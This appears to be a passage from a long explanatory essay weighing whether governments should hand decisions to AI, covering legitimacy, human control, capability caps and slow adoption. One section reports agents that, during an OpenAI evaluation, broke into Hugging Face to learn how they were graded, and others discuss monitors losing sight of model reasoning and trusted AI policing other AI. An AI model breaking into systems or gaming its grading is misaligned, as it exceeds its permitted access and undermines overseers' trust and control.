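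Even with perfect representatives, whoever sets the order of the votes determines the result if the citizens' preferences run in a circle, as the five ministers' did. The representatives might also share faults. If 100 million of them ran on three companies' models, a small bias in one model could shift more votes than most election campaigns do.

In Parekh's list, the fourth proposal is Night Watchman and the fifth and strongest is God. Under the fifth, people who had built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned would let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. Alexander's suggested prompt, as Teslo quotes it, is "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander favours this version, and asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent and what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

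### Does governing well give a right to govern?

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz treats authority as a service. He argues that someone normally has legitimate authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following their directives than by relying on your own judgment. For example, a driver gets home more safely by obeying traffic signals than by judging every junction afresh. This test does not require the authority to be human.

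Raz's test supports less than a full handover, though, because it applies to each person and each subject separately. A machine could pass it for tracing intrusions, where almost everyone in the country wants the same thing. But when the machine decides who goes without heat, obeying it may serve people in the capital much better than people in the north, and good average results wouldn't give it authority over the northerners. Raz also made an exception for matters where deciding for yourself matters more than deciding correctly.

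David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), denies that expertise alone gives someone authority, even when the expert is right. A neighbour who invests brilliantly has no right to take over your savings, even though you might end up richer. Existing institutions sometimes give up accuracy on purpose, as Mowshowitz's *AI #191* (2026) argues in response to the suggestion that AI could replace juries. He thinks judges are already much more accurate than juries, but he values juries as a check on abuse and on overly strict readings of the law. He would let human jurors question an AI and overrule it, as long as they overruled it deliberately.

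A supporter of handover can reply that the machine's right to govern would come from consent, and that its good results would only be the reason people consented. If Claude 10 won an election, it would hold office on the same basis as any other president. This answer works fairly well for a single term but much less well for the strongest proposal, because people born later would live under a machine they never chose and could not remove. The human-primacy view's main objection is about whether a people may give up self-government at all, even willingly.

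### Who chooses the machine's values?

Machine soldiers that defend democracy need some idea of what democracy is, and somebody has to train it into them. A recent dispute illustrates the trouble this could cause. According to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026), Anthropic refused to sign a contract unless the US Department of Defense promised not to use its technology for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, complained that the department had become "dependent on this one provider", which wanted to insert its policy preferences into operations. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, although a court in California had found a parallel designation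 unconstitutional.

That quarrel was about the terms of a contract. A government would probably object far more to a weapon that judged its orders, and the objection would have some merit, because a company that trains the moral judgment of an army's weapons gets a kind of veto that no voter gave it. Reason takes the other side and argues that developers should make their models more libertarian so that no government can use them against its citizens, though a social democrat would presumably prefer different values.

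Developers could ask the public what values their models should have. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, once convened about 1,000 Americans to revise the document that sets out the values of Anthropic's Claude models. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) dismisses this as little more than market research, because the company decides whether to use the answers. It also quotes Amodei's suggestion that representative governments might one day have input into the document, but that legislation is too slow for this now. Amodei has separately suggested that a group of democratically elected governments might share oversight of the technology. Shared oversight would answer part of the complaint, but it would take years to negotiate, and citizens of countries outside the group would still live with values that others had approved.

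The economist Robin Hanson, whom *AI #191* quotes, raises another problem. Once an AI is in charge of something important, powerful people will press its maker to slant it their way, and the pressure should grow with the AI's authority. A bribe or threat that altered the training of an AI president could be worth more than winning an election, and could be very hard to detect. A handover intended to protect people from tyrants would therefore give a would-be tyrant a new target, the few engineers who run the AI's training.

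Some AI researchers have hoped to avoid choosing values at all. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) argues that no one has such a volition, because every person and every group is a coalition of competing wills. On this view, a permanent peace among those wills would make some of them lose for good. This is a strong objection to the fifth proposal, under which one machine would settle everything. It is weaker against personal representatives, who would bring people's disagreements to a negotiation and could reopen them the following year. Human governments also overrule people, but those who lose an election can usually try again.

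### What the election of Claude 10 takes for granted

Alexander expects readers to resist the story of Claude 10 by insisting it must have a hidden flaw, and he asks them to suppose it has none. This is a fair test of principle. People who would reject a president only because it was an AI, even if they knew it to be wise and honest, owe some explanation. Alexander points out that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama in 2008 can't have been looking mainly for someone who resembled them.

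But much of the dispute is about whether people could know such things about an AI, and in the story they do. A reader can therefore vote for Claude 10 in the story and oppose the constitutional amendment without contradiction. Suppose a good AI president would be worth 10 points more than the best human candidate, and one that only appeared good would do 100 points of damage. A voter who is certain the AI is good, as in the story, gains 10 points. If the probability that the AI is as good as it seems is q, the average gain is 10q − 100(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above about 91%.

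The human candidates in the story also seem to have no help. A fairer comparison would be between Claude 10 and a human president who could consult it. If its advice is as good as Alexander supposes, the country could get most of the benefit without changing the Constitution. Electing the AI would help only when a human president would have ignored good advice. Alexander seems to think this would happen often. He blames bad politicians for a great many avoidable deaths, and expects that another fifty years of decline at the recent pace would end in dictatorship, civil war or annihilation. Voters who are less pessimistic about human politicians have less reason to replace them.

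How sure the voter needs to be also depends on whether a mistake can be corrected. If Congress or the voters could remove a bad AI president after 20 points of damage instead of 100, the voter would need to be only 67% sure instead of 91%. An AI president who serves a four-year term therefore requires much less confidence than a machine asked to arrange the world, because that machine would decide whether the next election took place.

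## The case for keeping the final say with people

Someone could be certain that Claude 10 would govern well and still vote against it because they believe people ought to govern themselves. Most supporters of this human-primacy view also doubt that machines would govern as well as promised. That doubt could fade as machines improve, so the view needs a reason that would hold even if machines governed very well.

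### The governing machine of 1948

In December 1948, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, the Dominican friar and philosopher Dominique Dubarle wrote a review in *Le Monde* of *Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's book on control and communication in animals and machines. Dubarle imagined a governing machine ("machine à gouverner") that would collect information about production, markets and opinion and work out what people were likely to do next. He suggested that it might make up for the obvious inadequacy of the human brain in politics.

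Dubarle analysed the idea with game theory, which was then new. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game its citizens played, and could make anyone who resisted choose between ruin and planned cooperation. He thought this arrangement could be stable if most players were too ignorant to see that a skilled player was exploiting them, or if they willingly left their decisions to a few privileged players. In both cases, the machine could predict perfectly. He feared a world state that secured the average happiness of the masses through deliberate injustice, and thought any clear-minded person would find it worse than hell.

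Wiener replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) that he feared a person or a group would use such machines to control everyone else, or that leaders would govern by methods as indifferent to human possibilities as if a machine had designed them. He wasn't afraid that the machine itself would seize control, because it was far too crude.

Wiener also worried that machines might give us exactly what we ask for. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. A cabinet that tells a machine to minimise damage to the grid could likewise get what it asked for through harm it never intended. A machine that learns might be less literal, but Wiener pointed out that it need not decide as we would. He warned that people who pass their responsibility to the machine will find it coming back "seated on the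 whirlwind".

Wiener's point about responsibility still holds, although his reassurance about crude machines is out of date. Suppose a family in the north loses a grandmother to the cold and asks who decided to cut the power. The minister says the system recommended it, and the supplier says the minister signed. Unless somebody could have decided otherwise, the family has no one to hold responsible, even if the shutdown was the right decision.

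### Decisions nobody can follow

The philosopher John Danaher argues in "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016) that a legitimate way of making public decisions must let people take part in it and understand it. He uses "algocracy" to mean government that depends on algorithms. In his view, growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for participation and understanding, and so threatens the legitimacy of public decisions however good the results are.

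Danaher distinguishes the concern that decision-making systems are opaque from the complaint that governments collect data about people in secret. Disclosure and consent could in principle answer the second. They wouldn't help if nobody could follow how a system got from the data to its answer, even if everyone had agreed to the collection and could inspect the data.

A critic who judges governments purely by results will reject the first premise, but still needs a way to rank the results, and much of politics is a dispute about that ranking. The northern towns want heat, and the rest of the country wants its transformers saved. If ministers explain that they counted deaths from cold but left out people who depend on medical equipment at home, the northerners can challenge the omission, but without an explanation they can only say that they dislike the decision.

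Danaher's argument could also count against much of existing government, since few citizens could say how a central bank sets interest rates. However, other economists can follow the bank's reasoning, a parliament can question its governor, and a new law can change its mandate. Outside experts could similarly check a machine's decisions if they could read its reasoning. The argument is therefore much stronger against systems that no expert can follow than against machines in general.

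He considers two responses and finds neither satisfactory. People could resist algocracy, but they would give up its benefits. Or they could try to accommodate it by insisting on human review, improving their own mental abilities, watching the authorities in return, or working with algorithms of their own. He doubts that these measures would restore enough understanding. A citizen who needs one opaque system to interpret another may not understand the decision any better.

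### What a veto costs

Keeping the final say with people can make decisions worse. Suppose a machine answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions for a government and gets 50 wrong. Ministers review every answer and correct half of the mistakes, but they also overrule 4% of the 950 correct answers. They remove 25 mistakes and add 38, which leaves 63 instead of 50. If the machine makes only ten mistakes, the same ministers remove five and add about 40, which leaves about 45.

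The better the machine, the less often ministers should overrule it. But a supporter of human primacy can also argue that some mistakes are worse than others. In the first case, the review does more good than harm if one of the 25 mistakes the ministers caught was more than 14 times as harmful as an ordinary one. A veto that ministers use only against drastic or irreversible actions could do very little harm and still stop the worst errors, provided they can recognise them.

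The supporter can also accept the extra 13 mistakes for the sake of self-government. This is a respectable position, and people accept a similar trade-off when they let juries decide trials. But if some of those mistakes kill people, anyone who holds this position ought to say roughly how many would be too many.

### A company without managers

Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's strategic futures team, imagines an extreme case in his essay on the "silent consensus," published with OpenAI. As in Critch's automated firms, AI does all of a company's work, from research and contracts to manufacturing. The company outperforms even rivals whose employees use AI, so its managers and owners have a strong incentive to give up control. If this happens across the economy, markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

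Ball concedes that people might benefit tremendously if the machines cared about them, but he still objects. In the October lecture on which he based the essay, he argued that people are entitled to stay in charge of the world because they built its societies, according to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. In his view, AI systems may join the conversation, but they must recognise that it is a human one. He calls this attitude "human chauvinism".

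Having built something is a fairly weak reason to control it forever. The descendants of a town's founders get no more votes than people who moved there last year. The newcomers vote because they have to live with the town's decisions, and that reason would also support giving humans a say in a world that machines had largely built. It would support giving machines a say too, if things could go well or badly for them. Ball's appeal to history avoids that implication.

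Ball makes a better argument in *These Parchment Barriers*. He shares the drift view's fear that automation will free rulers from needing their citizens' cooperation, and concludes that no amount of scientific discovery or economic growth would justify the resulting long-run loss of individual autonomy. His objection is to people permanently losing their say in how they are governed, so a citizen could agree with all of it and still let a machine isolate infected substations.

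Ball's remedies may cause the problem he wants to prevent. They would keep the final say with people, but perhaps with very few. According to a review in the Harvard Salient, a student publication, Ball would stop development of the kinds of AI that could cause serious trouble, restrict knowledge of AI to a trusted few, and perhaps nationalise the industry. He prefers agreements and incentives to direct regulation, which he thinks could drive dangerous work underground. The reviewer shares Ball's goal but objects that his solution would leave a few companies with a monopoly.

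### Amodei and the argument against autocracy

Dario Amodei of Anthropic refuses to trade self-government for better decisions. He said so in reply to an Axios report, which CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* dates to 25 November 2026. Unnamed sources had told Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* says the sources described a consensus among some employees associated with Amodei that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Anthropic disputed the portrayal, and a spokesperson said that Amodei had repeatedly advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

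Axios also quoted an old Anthropic slide that came out in litigation, about a "utopia ruled by god in a box". The newsletter Obsolete attributes it to Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, and quotes the whole line, a question about the company's vision for a better world. The slide shows that somebody senior used the phrase several years ago, but it is weak evidence of what Anthropic plans to do now.

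NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes a reply in which Amodei points out that advocates of autocracy have claimed since ancient times that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but says that even if it were true, people should never give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He thinks this argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI".

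Part of the case against autocrats also applies to rule by AI. But people have also opposed autocrats because they enrich themselves, punish anyone who brings bad news, and leave their heirs to fight over the throne. Claude 10, as Alexander describes it, has no self-interest and needs no heir. Only the appeal to self-determination applies unchanged, so Amodei's case depends entirely on it.

Plato thought that appeal was mistaken. In the *Republic* he compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors quarrel over the helm and ignore the one person who knows how to navigate. Obsolete similarly compares letting people run the world beside much wiser machines to letting an eight-year-old dock a cruise ship. A common reply to Plato is that knowing how to reach a port gives a navigator no special right to choose the destination. In the same way, a machine may be able to work out how to save the transformers,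 but the country has to decide how much cold in the north to accept to save them.

The reply is weaker if only the navigator knows which ports the ship can reach, because the navigator can then limit the choice of destination. This is the problem of agenda control again. Ministers need enough independent knowledge to ask whether there is another option, which is close to what Danaher means by comprehension.

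Amodei's "never" also needs a qualification. Democracies already let judges and central bankers make binding decisions that voters can't directly reverse, partly because this produces better results. Few people think this gives up self-government, mainly because elected legislatures created these offices and can reform or abolish them. If that is the reason, then Amodei's principle rules out permanent government by machines but allows limited delegation that the people can revoke.

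### Where a task becomes government

Amodei distinguishes governing from doing tasks. He objects to an AI that runs the world, but not in general to one that drives a car, designs a cancer drug or writes an entire program. He also wants limits on some tasks. AI systems that build their successors with too little supervision might improve faster than people can control, and sudden automation might put too many people out of work. Researchers also can't always trust an AI's work on AI safety. Sometimes people may prefer to do things themselves.

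Ball's company is a difficult case for this distinction. Its machines only carry out tasks, from research to contracts, and pass no laws. Yet if most companies worked this way, people would lose control of the economy, and with it much of what a government can decide. Amodei's own first example raises the same problem. Building the next AI model is a software task, but how fast it happens may matter more to a country than most of the laws its parliament passes that year.

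The distinction between a task and government is still useful when a decision forces some people to bear a loss for others. For example, a system that traces an intrusion through the grid is performing a task, but choosing who goes without heat is government. When a system does both by recommending a shutdown based on its own weighing of the losses, ministers could ask it to show its estimates separately from the weight it gives each loss, so that they could accept the estimates and change the weights.

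Obsolete raises a different objection, that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such a technology at all, and that Amodei has already made that choice for everyone. It grants that there is some merit in letting machines take over where they are better at getting what everyone prefers. But it argues that individuals handing over particular decisions is very different from a small group of technologists doing so for everyone, permanently. Inventors don't usually hold a referendum first, so the objection to building without asking may also apply to most inventions. It has more force against Amodei than against most inventors, because he himself expects the technology to be a general substitute for human labour.

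### A limit on how far machines may get ahead

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, executives Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. They disagree with supporters of handover, who treat alignment as the main condition for giving a machine authority. To keep people in control, they propose evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and for the first they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the system.

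Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the correct next word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another. The geometric mean of the two is one quarter, so the model's perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words.

A limit of this kind would address part of Danaher's worry. A minister may be able to check advice from a system somewhat more capable than the ministry's own experts, but probably not from one that surpasses those experts as far as they surpass a child. Perplexity is only a rough guide to that gap, because two systems that predict text equally well can differ greatly in what they can do when given tools and a week to work. The proposal also lets the limits rise as human capabilities grow, and if those capabilities include what people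 can do with AI assistance, each new assistant would justify allowing a more powerful system.

Altman calls it a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The company reports that caution has already slowed its work, because in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It wants shared standards so that careful developers don't fall behind. These standards may be needed urgently, because Brockman expects one of the main methods of monitoring to become less effective. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, he said advanced models may do more of their computation without writing out their reasoning.

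By then it was hard to find an AI executive who would publicly defend rule by machines. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, also rejected transferring control of society to AI. Elon Musk has long predicted that people will end up like pet Labradors, and Altman said he didn't want to be one. Such statements are easy to make, and Yeni Şafak's account of the Axios report adds that Anthropic's competitors privately fear a political reaction to talk of ceding control, which gives them a reason to reject the idea publicly whatever they believe. Amodei dismissed some of his rivals' language as "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", since they keep releasing products that automate more work.

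Politicians could turn the sentiment into rules. Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office's announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and independent checks. Those checks would face the same difficulty as arms inspections, because it is harder to verify that a minister used their own judgment than that they signed a decision.

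### Closing the gates

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) thinks people can't stay in control of AGI and so shouldn't build it. He describes AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can be extremely useful and still be a tool. A system with all three at or above the level of the best humans can replace people entirely, and a strongly superhuman one could replace companies or nations. Aguirre expects such systems to absorb power instead of giving it to whoever builds them, so he thinks the companies and countries racing to build them are wrong about what they would gain.

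He wants governments to track the computing power that AI uses and to cap it both for training models and for running them, which would limit how fast a system can operate. Because only a few companies make the specialised chips, he believes governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain, partly with security features in the chips themselves. Developers of systems that combined all three properties would be strictly liable for any harm, meaning that a victim wouldn't have to prove negligence, while developers of more limited systems would get some protection from liability. The most dangerous systems would also need extensive proof of safety before anyone built or used them.

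A fixed cap on computation would become less restrictive as software improved. If developers needed a third as much computation each year for the same ability, then after three years the cap would allow systems that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and companies would have a strong interest in persuading them not to.

The cabinet's system shows a second weakness in Aguirre's scheme. The scheme would allow the government both a program that isolates infected substations by itself, because it is autonomous but narrow, and a general adviser that can only make recommendations, because it lacks autonomy. But if ministers approve everything the adviser recommends, it is in effect autonomous. Limiting computing power would not prevent that, though it would keep the adviser weaker, which should make its mistakes more frequent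 but easier to notice.

Aguirre doesn't permanently rule out handing over authority. He says humanity might eventually choose to build more sovereign systems, less like tools and more like wise benefactors, once it knows how to do so safely. He insists that humanity as a whole should make that choice deliberately. He therefore disagrees with Alexander partly about when to decide and who should decide, whereas Amodei's principle would rule out government by AI at any date.

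### Is there a stable alternative?

Mowshowitz would avoid a handover by not building superintelligence. He thinks most other opponents of a handover have no plan that would be both better and stable, and writes in *AI #197* that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan." In his view, AI companies mostly know that a handover is unpopular and a poor solution. They talk about doing something democratic and hope that wiser machines will help them work out what.

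Ball quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as roon, on why human control might be unstable. Roon observes that whatever an organisation originally set out to do, it succeeds by bringing the machine future closer and giving more of itself to it. Ball's company does this when it removes its managers. To keep human control, a government would have to resist the same temptation every year, because giving in once would be enough to lose it.

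Boaz Barak replies that people can use AI to keep control of AI. Trusted systems would monitor the others and help keep every misaligned system too weak to endanger the world. This requires the trusted systems to stay ahead. Barak expects the attempt to fail on the current path, and Mowshowitz objects that even a better path would need a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce. Altman and Brockman propose a way to measure such a cap. They also say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. That principle would lead them to Mowshowitz's conclusion if no safeguard proved good enough.

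Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, more modestly wants companies to report how much of their AI development they have automated, so that governments can see how much people still direct. Such reporting wouldn't stabilise anything by itself, but a legislature can hardly enforce a limit on something it can't see. Some people in the industry may also want outside limits. Ruxandra Teslo told a reporter that they want an external force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own.

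An alternative can also be worth having even if it doesn't last. If an agreement to hold back has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, it has only about a 35% chance of surviving ten years. But on average it lasts about a decade, and researchers could spend that time learning how to tell a trustworthy machine from one that only seems trustworthy. The danger is that the agreement might end in a sudden race, with several governments panicking and delegating to machines they haven't tested. Aguirre's deliberate choice by humanity as a whole would then no longer be possible.

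Mowshowitz's objection is also about superintelligence, but governments can come to depend on much weaker systems. Instead of handing over control to a machine like the grid operator's, the cabinet can keep its own engineers, make the supplier show its estimates, and decide before the winter which regions it will never black out without a vote.

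## The case that institutions will change too slowly for machines to govern soon

The cabinet may have more years to prepare than Ball or Mowshowitz expects. Before any machine can recommend cutting power to the north, a company has to build one that works with substation equipment of very different ages. The grid operator then has to buy it, satisfy a regulator and an insurer, and retrain the control room staff. Supporters of the slow-change view expect these steps to take far longer than improving the machine, and they think the delay will give people time to make sure they keep control of political decisions.

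### Four stages and their speeds

*AI as Normal Technology*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the best-known case for this view. By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which transformed societies, but over decades and in ways that people could influence. Researchers invent methods such as large language models, companies build products from them, people start using the products, and eventually organisations, habits and laws adapt. Researchers can start inventing methods much faster without organisations, habits and laws adapting any faster.

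Their main historical example is electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power did little for measured productivity. Factory owners saw large gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. A finance ministry that gives every official an AI assistant but keeps the same forms, committees and deadlines is still early in that process.

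Suppose a government needs five years to give an AI system a formal role in emergency shutdowns. Specifications, software and testing take two years, and consultation, legislation and court challenges take three. If AI does the technical work ten times faster, the whole process still takes 3.2 years, and it would take three even if the technical work were instantaneous. To finish in less than three years, ministers would have to cut the time other people have to object.

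Software engineering, where AI has advanced furthest, gives the view some support. In Mounk's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, a 2026 interview, Narayanan says that AI now writes most code, yet the number of software engineers is still growing. He divides the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and taking responsibility for it. AI has reduced the time spent writing code, and the other two parts have expanded to fill it. Ball has also said that displacement has lagged behind predictions. But job counts are a poor measure of political reliance on AI, because a minister who signs whatever the system recommends still has a job and full legal responsibility. Mounk also asks whether companies that organise themselves around AI from the start might eventually automate deciding what to build and delivering it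 too.

### Law, liability and a correction

Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will fare or behave, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old, partly because newer methods are harder to test. Epic, a health software company, built a tool for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own trials but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The tool took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in the trials came partly from the doctor's own diagnosis. A system trained to detect intrusions using the grid operator's old records could fail in the same way if those records showed which substations the analysts had already isolated.

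Regulators can also put careless companies at a disadvantage. Cruise, a self-driving car company that took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly expect governments to be careful, because a country that adopts unsafe AI will suffer most of the accidents itself. States did not race to build nuclear power stations as they did nuclear weapons.

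This is a good reason to expect caution from hospitals and power companies, but a weaker reason to expect it from a cabinet. Courts in many countries won't award damages for a policy choice, so a minister who blacks out the wrong region risks an inquiry or an election defeat more than a lawsuit. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, and they set aside foreign cyberattacks when they discuss competition between countries. They therefore offer little against the rivalry view where it is strongest, in decisions such as whether to strike back at the attacker.

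Narayanan and Kapoor also put little trust in requiring a person to approve every action. They expect that person to start approving actions without checking them, or the organisation to lose out to a less careful one. They prefer audits, live monitoring, automatic cut-offs and tight limits on what a system can access. Nuclear reactors already work somewhat like this, with narrow automatic tools making the fastest adjustments and people controlling the plant.

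All of this assumes that companies take precautions too, and in 2026 OpenAI, one of the leading companies, didn't. Hundreds of its agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find out how they were being graded. In September Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they had been too confident that AI companies would adopt basic controls, and had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models. They had also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as cybersecurity.

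Narayanan and Kapoor still think the episode supports their expectation of gradual change. The agents did little serious harm and hid their tracks badly, so the public learned of the problem early and reacted fiercely. The two want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their agents do, and they think standards for how AI companies run themselves are an important way to slow frontier AI development. They admit it is an open question whether companies will change. Their concession about testing considerably weakens their original argument, because slow adoption can't protect anyone from a system that does its damage before customers adopt it.

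### Decisions without an agreed score

Tests and lawsuits need some agreement about what counts as failure. People can agree that a sepsis tool fails when it misses sepsis, but they can argue for years over whether a budget has failed. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* that better AI can't remove this difficulty.

Rehak compares several uses of AI. Hardly anyone disputes the goal or method of a system that predicts when a machine part will break. A system that helps pupils learn has a popular goal, but parents and teachers may disagree about collecting data on children's behaviour and friendships, or about the role of teachers. A system that makes "better" political decisions has no agreed goal. Somebody has to make the political decision about what "better" means before the system can optimise anything. If an AI system rated a car-free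 city as the best design, residents would resume the original dispute by arguing about how its developers had weighed parking against the safety of cyclists.

This can happen even when everyone accepts the machine's facts. Suppose the cabinet's system correctly estimates that shutting down the north will kill 300 people and cost $1 billion, while keeping the grid running will kill 100 people and cost $3 billion. The shutdown would save $2 billion but kill 200 more people, so it is the better choice only if a life is valued at less than $10 million. The US Department of Transportation values a prevented death at about $13 million when it assesses safety measures, while its British counterpart values one at between £2 million and £3 million. The machine would therefore keep the grid running if it used the American value and cut off the north if it used the British one.

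Rehak's account of the technology is out of date, since it describes language models as systems that merely recombine their training text. The argument about goals doesn't depend on that account, because the grid system in the example makes no mistakes. But the argument only shows that a machine can't make a political decision apolitical. Governments may still let machines decide, and a ministry could adopt its supplier's default value for a life without noticing that it had chosen one.

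The lack of an agreed way to score political decisions probably slows their formal delegation to machines. No trial could show to everyone's satisfaction that a machine writes better budgets than a parliament, so a legislature that demanded proof would wait a long time. But if a government had already started using a machine to write budgets, it would also be hard to show that the machine's budgets were worse.

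### Officials who don't wait for their institutions

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest users, rather than the most careful, will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. A hospital may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but the group thinks most of this ChatGPT use began without any decision by the hospitals. It cares most about adoption by the AI companies themselves, politicians and their staff, and the military.

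In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor object to such figures. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

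Working hours are a reasonable measure of economic change, but a government can make a major decision in a few minutes. When the United States announced tariffs on most of the world in April 2025, critics noticed that the rates followed a crude formula much like the one that popular chatbots suggested. The government denied having used AI, and a person could easily have thought of such a simple formula. But if a staffer did get it from a chatbot, it would have taken only one session and no procurement process, and the effect on working hours would have been too small to measure.

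Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to expect that states will be slow to give machines formal powers. But officials can come to rely on machines in practice without any new law or equipment. A minister can ask the same system for advice every morning and gradually stop asking anyone else. Slow procurement might even encourage this reliance, if officials who can't get an approved system use an unapproved one on their phones, where no auditor will see it.

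The two camps agree on some of what should be done. In a joint statement, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, members of both camps say they want to prevent AI from controlling critical systems by itself, and want governments to get better at tracking the technology (Kapoor et al., 2025).

### Who gains from the machine's help

Gradual change can still move power from one part of the state to another. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, don't expect AI to govern us fully anytime soon. But they think governments already use AI to govern, largely without the public having noticed or agreed. AI makes whoever uses it more powerful, so they want people to use it in ways that spread power instead of concentrating it.

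A legislator's office that used AI mainly to turn the party leadership's positions into bills would be giving away its own power. It could also use AI to put the member's own ideas into legal language, which a lobbyist might otherwise do, or to make sense of letters from thousands of constituents. Schneier and Sanders are similarly comfortable with judges choosing their own AI tools, but they worry about one large company's product spreading through the whole judiciary.

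If judges all follow the same AI model, their court can become less accurate even as each judge becomes more accurate. Suppose three judges each get a difficult question wrong 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority will then be wrong about 10% of the time. If all three start following a model that is wrong 15% of the time, the court will also be wrong 15% of the time, because the judges no longer correct one another. Someone who evaluated the judges separately would miss this, because each one improved.

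The principle is hard to put into practice because a single product is usually cheaper to buy and easier to secure, and a party leader has little reason to pay for tools that help members rebel. A slow pace gives legislatures time to insist on variety, but one supplier could also become the standard in that time.

### A government that falls behind

Slow adoption may also leave a government unable to do its job. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, warns that the US federal government is adopting AI more slowly than the companies it is supposed to oversee. Skilled staff are scarce, procurement is complicated and many computer systems are old. Officials also stand to lose more than they gain by trying something new. The Department of Defense accounts for 70–90% of federal AI contracts, so the overall figures overstate adoption in the civilian agencies that write and enforce most rules.

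Even a constant delay becomes more serious when AI improves quickly. At the pace METR measured, a regulator one year behind would use agents that can handle 2.7-hour tasks while companies used agents that can handle 27-hour tasks. A year later, with the same delay, the figures would be 27 and 270 hours. The regulator's agents could then handle tasks ten times as long, yet the regulator might understand less of what the companies were doing.

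Vaintrob's worst case is a "state capacity collapse", in which the government becomes largely ineffective, companies regulate themselves, and some public functions pass into private hands. Narayanan and Kapoor also warn that if governments move too slowly, private firms may take over basic functions with less accountability, though they blame haste for New York City's chatbot, which told businesses to break the law. Vaintrob suggests preparing private or foreign alternatives to key government functions in case of a collapse. This might keep services running, but it would give those providers some of the authority the plan is meant to protect.

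The other danger is that a government that has put off using AI for years may suddenly want it everywhere after a conspicuous failure. By then the best systems will probably be more capable and come from fewer companies, and officials will have no experience with them and no time to test them properly. In the grid attack, a cabinet that had never tried an AI adviser might connect one that night and give it more control than a cabinet with ten years' practice would consider.

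A reader of *The AI Adoption Gap* on the forum LessWrong doubts that outside help could arrive so fast, because anything prepared elsewhere would still need approvals, procurement and staff training. The 2020 pandemic suggests that governments can skip some of these steps. The British House of Commons let members take part by video within about a month of the first lockdown. The government also bought billions of pounds' worth of protective equipment without competitive tenders, and a good deal of it proved unusable. Governments can suspend the rules for buying a system in an emergency, but officials would still lack the experience to judge what they had bought.

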